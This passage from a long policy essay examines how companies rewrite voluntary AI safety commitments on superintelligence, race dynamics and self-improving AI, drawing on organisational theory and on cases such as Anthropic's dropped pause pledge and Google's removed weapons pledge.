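Meta, which does train frontier models, has added an adjective to the term. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter about "personal superintelligence", which people would "direct [...] towards what they value in their own lives", as PPC Land quotes it. This describes who directs the system, whereas the original definition is about how capable it is. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) presents the choice for the rest of the decade as one between "a tool for personal empowerment" and a force for replacing large parts of society. Calling it a tool assumes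 that people will be able to direct it, which people who worry about superintelligence doubt.

The letter does cite risks from superintelligence as a reason for Meta to be more careful about which models it releases openly, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025). A later, much longer letter also addresses the hazard in principle 23. In it, Zuckerberg argues that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, and that if they lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals", according to PPC Land. This makes fear of concentrated power an argument for Meta to win. The argument could be right, but every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make a version of it, and if they all act on it, the race speeds up.

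Some of this is ordinary marketing. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as looking forward to "advancing personal superintelligence for people around the world in 2026", as though the company already had such a product and was improving it. Meta was far more guarded in its 10-K for 2024, which its lawyers had to be able to defend, and warned of "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services" (quoted in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues).

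The evidence for these new uses is strong for SoftBank and Meta because it comes from their own documents, but it is weak for companies in general. SoftBank funds a frontier developer and Meta is one, so their documents can't show how a retailer or a bank would use the word.

### General intelligence with and without a qualifier

METR's *AGI* gives the common definition of artificial general intelligence as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". It also quotes a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security, which refers to "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". SoftBank's definition, AI with "intelligence equivalent to humans", fits both well enough.

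In 2025 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, introduced a narrower term than AGI, "Enterprise General Intelligence". It means AI that is both capable and consistent at business tasks. Such a system could handle sales records reliably but be unable to do most other things people do, so it would not be AGI. The word "Enterprise" makes the difference fairly plain, so a customer is unlikely to think that Salesforce is selling a general replacement for human thought. The term borrows some prestige from AGI, but a company buying software probably needs consistency more than a system that can do everything. One company's product language is weak evidence of any wider change in what "general intelligence" means.

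Frontier developers also edit their language. OpenAI's stated mission is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) found that the company had removed the word "safely", which appeared in every earlier version it filed with the US tax authority. A mission statement on a tax form doesn't control how a company tests its models, so the edit is better evidence of what OpenAI wants to emphasise than of what it does.

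### Self-improvement as a sign of progress

Zuckerberg's 2025 letter also mentions glimpses of "AI systems improving themselves", according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", as SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports. He seems to mean self-improvement in the original sense, but he offers it as evidence that Meta's goal is achievable, while principle 22 treats it as a reason for strict control. In its safety framework, which Saeri and colleagues quote, Amazon treats self-improvement as a hazard because automated AI research could speed up the development of models that pose severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

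In 2026 many start-ups went further and made recursive self-improvement their purpose. Principle 22 covers systems "designed to" improve themselves, so it fits these start-ups better than it fit almost any company that existed when the principles appeared. These start-ups are also small and new, so American state laws are unlikely to require safety frameworks from them.

It is harder to establish how much companies mean by "self-improving AI", because the term can refer to a model that writes code for its successor while people choose the goals and check the work, or to a system that does all of this alone. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it was adding to its software by May 2026, but that human review had become the bottleneck. A start-up could truthfully describe a similar arrangement as self-improving AI, even though people still set its pace. There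 is good evidence that companies now advertise self-improvement, but very little on how many apply the strict controls that principle 22 calls for.

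## Why do companies rewrite what they adopt?

The wish to impress investors can explain why a company puts "superintelligence" in its mission statement, but not why Cohere replaced danger thresholds with a check that each model is no worse than the last, or why IBM told designers to align AI with the values of a "user group". Sociologists and political scientists have studied changes like these since the 1970s, in organisations such as schools, hospitals and governments. Some argue that organisations adopt promises in order to look respectable, then keep them separate from their daily work. Others argue that organisations change promises to suit the work they already do.

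### Adopting a promise to look respectable

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many policies because other people expect them to, whether or not the policies help with the work. They called these expectations "myths", meaning widely accepted ideas of how a proper organisation behaves. Conforming makes an organisation look legitimate, so investors, employees and officials are readier to support it, and it lowers the risk of being accused of negligence. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from that accusation even if nobody enforces it, and an economist's forecast can reassure investors even if nobody in the company reads or believes it.

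Such rules are general, and following them strictly can get in the way of particular jobs. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations usually solve this by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between formal policy and daily activity. Managers state goals vaguely, leave the details to professionals, gather little data on results and turn inspections into formalities. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and governments often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value.

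Companies that adopt AI commitments to look respectable are likely to keep all three clauses vague and avoid any test they could fail. This is easier with these clauses than with a promise of reliability, because customers can find out whether a chatbot gives accurate answers but not whether its maker would handle superintelligence well. However, a wish to look respectable does not by itself explain much rewriting. Copying principle 22 word for word takes less work than drafting a substitute and looks just as good to readers who never check. A company gains from editing the text only if it expects that someone, such as a court or a customer, may hold it to the words.

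Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether organisations that rely on ceremony serve society better or worse than others.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a company adopts a rule and doesn't follow it. For example, a developer might promise to test its models for self-replication and never run the test. In means–ends decoupling, a company follows the rule faithfully, but the activity does little for the rule's purpose. An example would be a developer that scanned its models for thousands of software vulnerabilities and reported this as its work on loss of control, since the scans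 improve security but reveal little about control. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common, because outside monitoring makes it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies.

### Pressure to resemble other organisations

The same expectations reach many organisations at once. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described a paradox in which "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". They identified three pressures that produce this similarity. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who don't know what to do copy a company that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because lawyers or engineers with similar training recommend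 similar things.

All three pressures could plausibly shape AI commitments. The White House obtained almost identical promises from 15 companies within two months, and JPMorgan Chase and Coinbase described AI fraud to investors in nearly the same sentence. If these pressures are decisive, whole groups of companies should keep or drop the three clauses, depending on what governments, rivals and professional advisers expect of the group, and much less on each company's own products.

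Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages by which a norm, or standard of behaviour, spreads from a few advocates to nearly every government. Advocates first persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the norm "cascades" as others follow to seem legitimate, to fit in or to think well of themselves. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. For example, 20 countries, about a third of those then in existence, gave women the vote between 1848, when campaigners for women's rights met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. Some 48 more did so in the next 20 years, even where no domestic movement demanded it.

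Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely start to spread rapidly before a third of states adopt them, but they did not explain why, so the figure is only a rough guide for companies. The sudden rise in the share of S&P 500 companies that mention AI risk to investors could be a cascade, with companies following one another, or it could be every company responding to a new technology at the same time. Far fewer than a third of large listed companies have adopted the clause on self-improvement.

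It also matters who adopts a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. In the campaign against land mines, France and Britain were critical because they made the mines. For principle 22, the critical companies are frontier developers. A furniture retailer that promises to control self-improving AI is not critical, just as a country that neither made nor used land mines was not.

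The content of a norm may affect how far it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink review evidence that clear and specific norms do better than complex ones. Norms of equality before the law also tend to spread, as do norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when the harm quickly follows its cause. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes succeeded, while a temperance campaign organised by many of the same people did not. Fairness fits this pattern well, and it is among the most common subjects in company AI principles. Superintelligence and self-improvement fit it badly, because the chain of events leading to any harm is long and disputed. But some scholars doubt that content determines which norms spread. Richard Price argued that states singled out chemical weapons for prohibition even though they are no more terrible than other weapons.

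One sign of a norm is that people feel they have to justify breaking it. The US government explained at length why it needed land mines in Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as evidence that it recognised the norm against them. Cohere gave reasons for not writing a plan for catastrophic risks, so by this test it recognised that people expected one. Samsung gave no reasons, so its framework provides no such evidence.

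### Changing a promise until it fits

Other researchers start with the organisation that receives a norm. *How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004) examines Southeast Asia, where rulers had long borrowed Indian ideas selectively. They took up the Hindu idea of a universal sovereign because it raised their own standing, but they kept older local beliefs about a ruler's spiritual energy. Acharya uses the term localisation for this process, in which local people actively rework a foreign idea until it agrees with what they already believe and do. They may graft it onto an existing norm, or prune it by keeping only the parts that fit.

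Acharya tested the idea on two proposals that reached ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian governments, in the 1990s. The first drew on a European norm of "common security", which advocates in the region had recast as "cooperative security". It led to formal security talks and a new institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The second, which would have weakened ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs, produced only some weak policy tools. On Acharya's account, the security norm succeeded because it could build on ASEAN's existing practices rather than replace them, and add to the association's prestige.

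If companies behave this way, they would keep the clauses they can attach to something they already do. Principle 5 would become a statement about partnerships, and principle 22 would become part of product testing. Most companies would drop a rule that could stop a launch, because they have no existing practice to attach it to. Localisation can also raise the status of the older practice. For example, the White House commitments gave new significance to Palantir's existing reward scheme for reporting security flaws.

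For Acharya, localisation can prune a norm only "without compromising its core attributes". A company that keeps a heading and changes everything under it has replaced the norm instead of localising it.

In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry described activists who translated international human rights law for local communities, explaining it in terms that made sense there. The more closely such translators match an idea to local ways of thinking, the more readily people accept it, but the less it challenges existing arrangements. Engineers will probably listen to a manager who describes loss of control as a quality problem, but they may then treat it like any other defect and leave it until after release if the schedule is tight.

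Sahlin-Andersson (1996), in *Imitating by Editing Success*, studied how stories about a practice change as they spread, including those about American science parks that inspired imitations in Sweden. People who retell these stories follow unwritten editing rules. They leave out details of the original time and place, present events as a logical plan with a clear cause and result, and give the practice an attractive label. Editing principle 5 in this way would remove the rivalry between laboratories that made corner-cutting dangerous and leave a general recommendation to cooperate.

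In *Made to Fit* (2010), Ansari, Fiss and Zajac divided fit into three types:

- Technical fit depends on whether the practice works with the organisation's technology.
- Cultural fit depends on whether it agrees with the organisation's beliefs.
- Political fit depends on whether it suits the interests of powerful people in the organisation.

They also distinguished fidelity, which is how closely the adopted version resembles the original, from extensiveness, which is how fully the organisation applies it. A test for self-replication has poor technical fit with a model that summarises text on a phone. IBM's scepticism about existential risk suggests poor cultural fit. A promise to help rivals with safety has poor political fit at almost any company where managers' bonuses depend on beating those rivals.

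Fit can also explain why companies that copy the same source end up with different documents. In *When mimicry leads to divergence*, a study of professional esports teams, Balachandran and Clement (2025) argue that the parts of a strategy depend on one another. If a part interacts with the rest differently in the imitator than in the original, its effects are harder to foresee and the imitator is less likely to copy it. A threshold for dangerous capabilities is probably such a part, since in a frontier developer it works together with specialist tests, levels of security and a committee that can delay a release. Samsung would have had to build most of that before the threshold could have any effect.

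Edited versions sometimes spread beyond where they were written. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) argues that localised norms often spread to other places and up to international bodies. The OECD's 2026 questionnaire may be an example. It divides companies by role, as the September 2023 White House text had begun to do, but the OECD could easily have arrived at that division independently.

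### Who does the rewriting

Small groups wrote most of the company principles in private, so we have little direct evidence of who proposed which change. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American civil rights law suggests that managers and their professional advisers play a large part. The law banned discrimination but was vague about what compliance involved, so personnel staff and lawyers created policies, special offices and complaint procedures as ways to comply. In *Diversity Rhetoric and the Managerialization of Law*, Edelman, Fuller and Mara-Drita (2001) traced how management writers widened the subject from legally protected groups to "diversity", which could include differences that no civil rights law covers, such as ways of thinking. These writers presented diversity as good for business. Under the coding scheme, this is a reframing, because the subject sounds much the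 same but the duty has changed.

Edelman also found that courts came to treat companies' own procedures as evidence of compliance. Something similar may be happening with AI. Frontier developers invented the safety framework as a voluntary document, and California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one. But Edelman's account is about law, and no law requires a typical adopter to act on the three clauses. The account should apply best to companies such as Naver, which revised its framework after South Korea's AI law took effect.

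In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 employees who put AI principles into practice at 19 organisations. Many said this work started only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and depended on individuals who took it on in addition to their usual jobs. Companies seldom gave credit for it when they judged performance.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their companies focused on product launches and set numerical goals, but ethical progress is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the relationships these workers relied on. Workers who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Ali and colleagues concluded that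 policies, practices and outcomes did not match, a finding that covers both kinds of decoupling.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley companies. They found that three common beliefs influence this work: that talented technical people can settle ethical questions themselves, that technology can solve ethical problems, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do.

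Under these conditions, an employee will make the most progress on a problem that can be measured, that a software tool can address, and whose solution brings a benefit before the next launch. Bias in a hiring tool often meets all three criteria, while self-improvement in accounting software meets none, and a colleague who raised it might reasonably be unsure how to start work on it. Racing against competitors is even harder to address, because the remedy could be to delay the launch.

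The interviewees worked mainly on fairness and similar subjects, and many were responsible for applying principles that executives or lawyers may have written. The interviews are good evidence of the pressures inside technology companies but weaker evidence of who removed any of the three clauses, and they provide little evidence about banks or retailers.

### Testing the explanations

None of these writers was discussing AI commitments, so the predictions below are inferences, and some are looser than others.

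| Source of the explanation | Superintelligence | Race dynamics | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Kept as a vague ideal | Kept as a vague promise to cooperate | Kept, without a test that could fail |
| DiMaggio and Powell | Absent unless peers include it | Stock wording that many companies share | Same wording wherever one authority asks for it |
| Finnemore and Sikkink | Rare, because the harm is remote | Rare, because the harm is indirect | Spreads only after leading developers adopt it |
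| Acharya | Attached to an existing mission, or pruned | Attached to existing partnerships | Attached to existing product tests |
| Merry | Explained as a benefit to customers | Explained as trust between suppliers and customers | Explained as reliable software |
| Sahlin-Andersson | Attractive label kept, original worry removed | Cooperation kept, rivalry removed | Label kept, rapid growth removed |
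| Ansari and colleagues | Dropped far from the frontier | Technically easy to keep, politically hard | Kept only by makers of capable models |
| Edelman | Dropped, because no law requires it | Dropped, because no law requires it | A compliance procedure where a law applies |
| Bromley and Powell | A mission with no work behind it | Forums that do not reduce corner-cutting | Tests that do not measure self-improvement |

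IBM's instruction to follow the values of a user group fits several of these explanations, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. It could be pruning, a translation into designers' terms, a response to poor technical fit or a manager's version of an ethical duty. Palantir's decision to extend red-teaming to errors in customers' workflows also fits several explanations. The sentence that JPMorgan Chase and Coinbase share could be the result of either mimetic or normative pressure.

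The race clause, principle 5, is a more useful test of these explanations. If technical fit decided what survives, the clause should have survived best among ordinary companies, because any team that develops AI can follow it. Yet only one of 200 large companies described racing as a danger to safety. Political fit explains this better, because cooperating with rivals can delay a launch and may worry competition lawyers. Sahlin-Andersson's editing rules also fit the evidence well, since the White House and G7 texts kept the call for shared standards but left out the competition that made it necessary.

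Naver is probably the most informative case because it wrote two frameworks under different conditions. Its 2024 framework covered loss of control, although the planned checks may never have applied to its own models. Technical fit can't explain why Naver adopted a clause with so little bearing on its models, but Meyer and Rowan's theory can. By 2026, with AI in all its products and a new law to follow, Naver had replaced the clause with rules for services, as the work of Acharya, Ansari and colleagues, and Edelman would suggest. This suggests that pressure persuades a company to sign, and that the company fits the promise to its work later, when its staff have to use it.

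Cohere and Samsung fit the ceremonial explanation less well. A company that only wants to look respectable would likely make its promise vaguer, but both wrote documents with specific tests for the products they sell. Cohere also said openly what it was setting aside. Meyer and Rowan considered such open resistance a poor solution for most organisations, because it gives up a source of support. Cohere may have been seeking support from its business customers instead. But neither company kept the core of the Seoul commitments, a level of risk at which development stops, so by Acharya's standard they replaced the commitments rather than localising them.

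Technical fit doesn't easily explain the choices of some frontier developers either. Amazon and Meta had models worth testing for self-replication but apparently published no evidence of testing them by the end of 2024, while the much smaller Magic covered self-replication in its plan. Identity may explain Magic's choice. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments often adopt the norms of the group they want to belong to, and Magic wanted to be an AGI developer.

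The edits to the White House text are harder to interpret. They suggest that somebody expected the text to matter, because a company that doesn't intend to act has little need for an exception covering its contracts. However, the edits can't safely be attributed to the companies alone, because the government also had to agree to the text, and one edit widened the duties of companies behind the frontier.

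Some of the rewriting may instead come from confusion about what a company agreed to, as Samsung's two sets of promises in Seoul suggest.

### Two earlier voluntary programmes

Researchers cannot tell from the text of a commitment whether adopting it changes a company's conduct, but they have measured this for older programmes in other industries. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on subjects such as pollution and plant safety. In the 1990s the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

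King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms. American law required these facilities to report their toxic releases, so the data did not depend on the programme. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity and estimated what a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit. A plant that released 120 units when similar plants released 100 would be dirtier than expected.

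Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong, so the slower progress could be due to the kind of firm that joined rather than to joining itself. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate these explanations by using the characteristics of a firm's other plants to account for its decision to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. That is a large effect, given that pollution across their sample was falling by about 4% a year.

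In both Responsible Care and the White House commitments, prominent companies made promises while the public was worried about their industry, and they mostly assessed themselves. But the hazards differ. Almost any chemical plant can leak, so every member of Responsible Care had conduct to improve. A company that only uses other developers' models has no recursive self-improvement to control, so breaking a promise about it would change nothing. Also, no law makes AI developers publish a yearly figure for corner-cutting, so a company that ignored its promise would be harder to catch than a polluter. This probably makes decoupling more likely.

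The UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, is closer to the voluntary codes that ordinary companies follow. Members endorse broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and publish regular reports on their progress. The UN can remove a company that stops reporting, but it does not verify the reports. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) compared members with non-members among almost 3,000 American firms from 2000 to 2010, using outside ratings of their human rights and environmental records. Members did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental measures, and better only on superficial ones.

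Those results need some caution because ratings depend on what critics notice, and a company that joins a UN programme may attract more of their attention. The study also covers only American firms, although the Compact has members worldwide. Still, the Compact's design is very similar to that of the OECD's reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, which also relies on unchecked answers.

Nearly every company employs people and uses energy, so nearly every member of the Compact can keep or break its principles. Of the three clauses, only the one on racing is like this, so the comparison works best there. The record of both programmes is a reason to doubt that an AI developer would slow down because of a promise that carries no penalty.

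## Is the rewriting a failure or a reasonable adjustment?

Even if voluntary promises rarely change what companies do, their wording can matter because some later become law, as the safety frameworks of frontier developers did in California. Most ordinary companies can reasonably drop the clauses on superintelligence and self-improvement, as long as the developers whose models they use keep them. Dropping the race clause is harder to defend. Since 2025, several frontier developers have weakened their own promises, which makes it riskier for other companies to rewrite theirs.

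### The case for adjustment

The simplest argument for rewriting the commitments is that a company should promise only what it can control. If a company trains no advanced models, its customers learn nothing from a promise about self-improving AI. The full marks that Wang and colleagues gave companies for labelling images their models could not produce are similarly uninformative.

The argument is strongest for a company that rents a model over the internet, because the company does not have the weights and cannot retrain the model. It is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. Mistral, a French developer of such models, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can add the controls they need. A bank that adapts one of these models takes over some of the developer's duties,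 and the developer cannot recall a dangerous version. Still, most adaptation is minor and far from the automated AI research that principle 22 covers.

Duties that fit a company's role are also easier to check. A retailer that promises it can interrupt its shopping agent can test this by interrupting the agent, but nobody can test the retailer's promise about superintelligence. Even Anthropic, which has specialist teams for this work, found its own thresholds for severe risks hard to apply, and a maker of accounting software would probably find such thresholds harder. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that some models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did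 not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

However, a checkable duty is of little use if nobody checks it, and the OECD does not verify the reports it publishes. A company that tailors its own duties can also choose ones it already meets. The case for tailored duties is therefore stronger when a customer or regulator helps set them than when companies write their own.

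Defenders of adjustment can also point to a division of labour. A hospital relies on drug manufacturers to run clinical trials and does not promise to run its own, partly because a regulator would punish a manufacturer that skipped them. AI companies have not settled who does what. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) raises the question of whether developers or buyers should be accountable for AI systems. Mistral emphasises the choices its customers make, while Palantir said most of the White House commitments were meant for makers of foundation models. Each position is reasonable alone, but if a customer like Palantir used a model from a developer like Mistral, each could expect the other to deal with a hazard.

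### The case that something is lost

One objection to the rewriting is that companies get credit for signing a text and then adopt something weaker. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index provides some evidence of this. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no safety framework, but the reviewers scored them slightly higher for signing safety commitments, even though one reviewer called these "generic and used only as a reference". The credit was small, since two of the four companies received a D- in the frameworks category and the other two an F. Customers who see only a list of signatories may give more credit than experts who read the documents.

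The best reply is that a company can solve this problem by being honest about what it leaves out, without copying the original. Cohere said which risks it was setting aside, so customers can decide whether that matters. The objection is stronger against companies that sign a commitment without saying what they left out.

Another objection is that companies far from the frontier still buy and use frontier systems. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG is making Anthropic's model Claude available to more than 276,000 employees, according to Anthropic. KPMG has no self-improving model to control, but it decides which files Claude can read, what it can change and who reviews its work. Specific duties on AI agents cover these decisions better than principle 22 would, which supports seeing the rewriting as a reasonable adjustment. But customers' payments also fund the race between developers,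 which rules about agents don't address.

The last worry is that a clause loses force when nobody repeats it. Repetition seems to help. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. But all these companies develop models, so this is weak evidence that promises from ordinary companies would influence a frontier developer.

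The race clause is different because any company that builds AI products can keep or break it. Ordinary companies' silence about racing is therefore a real loss, and the fact that they don't build frontier models does not excuse it.

### Whether the original clauses deserve to survive

These arguments assume that the original texts were worth keeping, which Blue and Hogan (2024) doubt in *Getting democracy wrong*. They compare the 2017 conference with an earlier one at Asilomar on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on this research. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 to agree on safeguards that would let it resume, and the US National Institutes of Health turned these into funding guidelines in 1976.

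Many scientists remember the conference as a success, partly because it helped them avoid stricter regulation. Its critics think it let the people developing a technology decide which questions about it mattered. When several of the organisers returned for a meeting in 2000, the participants concluded that the model no longer worked, because opinion had become polarised and too many geneticists had commercial interests.

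Blue and Hogan make three charges against the AI version:

- The Future of Life Institute used it to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority. They argue that this distracts from existing harms such as surveillance and discrimination.
- The public had no say in the agenda, and prominent critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended nor signed.
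- People with a financial interest in AI coordinated the process, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the one in 1975.

The first charge is overstated. Only five of the 23 principles are in the longer-term group, and others deal with subjects such as privacy. Blue and Hogan also cite the document's opening reference to helping people in "decades and centuries ahead", but the same passage mentions tools that people already use every day. Self-improving AI was also easier to dismiss as remote in 2024 than it is now that start-ups advertise it. The other two charges are stronger, since participation was by invitation and the heads of leading laboratories took part.

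The charges have different implications for companies that rewrite the principles. If the main fault was the focus on the distant future, a company that dropped superintelligence and kept fairness improved the text. Blue and Hogan also point out that principle 12, on personal privacy, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them, so a company that protects both has improved on the original. But if the fault was that a small group with commercial interests made the decisions, most company principles are worse, because a few people inside one company usually wrote them in private. Blue and Hogan want stronger regulation to halt harmful uses of AI, which Cohere's and Samsung's frameworks don't provide either.

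The 1975 conference also supports both sides of the argument about Cohere. Berg attributed its success to a focus on plausible risks that experts could address, which resembles Cohere's preference for risks it can measure. But the biologists paused their research while the danger was still hypothetical.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't seem to have replied to Blue and Hogan directly, but it has since moved closer to them on self-regulation. Its 2025 statement makes strong public support a condition for developing superintelligence. In its 2026 index, the institute reports its panel's view that the credibility of frontier AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". Nine of the index's 37 indicators cover current harms, although the institute concedes that they probably understate the problem. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the 2017 signatories, has reached a similar conclusion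 about the commercial race, writing in a January 2026 essay that "the only solution is legislation" (quoted by Lockwood in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). None of this answers the charge about longtermism, and the institute still treats superintelligence as an extreme danger.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Frontier developers are a useful comparison because they can't argue that the clauses are irrelevant to them. If they kept their promises while other companies dropped theirs, a good explanation would be that the other companies are further from the frontier.

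Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, but kept its existing safeguards. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry.

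Besides citing the ambiguous thresholds, Anthropic said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe the company's main justification as a collective action problem in which less careful developers would take the lead if Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause.

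The change also affected Anthropic's version of principle 22. According to Williams and Freund, one earlier threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic promised that if a model reached it, the company would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If a model did all the work of junior researchers and sped up AI progress by 60%, two years of progress would take 2 / 1.6 = 1.25 years, so the model would cross the old threshold but not the new one. For models that cross the new threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap, but it only recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety.

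Under the coding scheme, the pause counts as dropped. The duty to argue that a model is safe counts as reframed, because it has moved from Anthropic to the industry in general. Unlike most ordinary companies' texts, the policy still mentions the hazard. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the details may have changed again.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the update, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The record partly supports him. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz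 still concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably than they had at first. They prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they value its new reports on the overall risk from its models, due every three to six months. They worry that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the reports, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work.

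The argument that the rewriting is more honest is a good one, but it also counts against the earlier versions. Many people thought the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. For over two years, the company probably received more credit than its text justified. Critics make the same complaint about signatories far from the frontier.

### Google's pledges and the July 2026 index

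Google removed a different kind of promise in February 2025. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in 2018 that it would not design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people or for surveillance that violated international norms. He said this after employees protested against Google's work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that the revised principles included neither promise. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote instead that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. They also mentioned "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

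These pledges are a good test of the claim that specific duties work better, although they were not versions of the three clauses. Google had written them itself, about its own products, in fairly plain language. That made their removal easy to notice but did not prevent it. Google also referred to competition when it announced the change, although under principle 5, developers should not let competition weaken their standards. The revised principles do not strictly contradict the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which Hassabis had signed, because most military uses of AI involve no such weapon.

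The July 2026 index covers more companies. Seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. The Future of Life Institute gives some detail on how all four retreated from their pause commitments:

| Company | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a unilateral pause with a promise to consider one, depending on competitors |
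| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | Effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework |
| Meta | Weakened its pause commitments |

The panel that made this judgment may grade harshly. Axios notes that it includes several researchers with strong concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Stuart Russell, has also advised the institute, according to Blue and Hogan. The institute also sponsored the Asilomar Principles, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement on superintelligence.

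The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. Anthropic's own announcement confirms that it restructured its commitments. The index gives less detail about Google DeepMind and Meta, so the evidence on those two is more limited.

Making a pause depend on competitors is understandable, but it greatly weakens the promise. Suppose a developer will pause only if six rivals do the same, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of pausing. The chance that all six pause is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If the rivals' promises also depend on one another, nobody may pause, because each company can truthfully say that the others have not.

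By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that every such proposal required companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms they could verify. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

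### What the retreats mean for distance from the frontier

Anthropic says it dropped its pause commitment because of competition. That is a better explanation than distance from the frontier, which can't be the reason because few companies are closer to the hazard.

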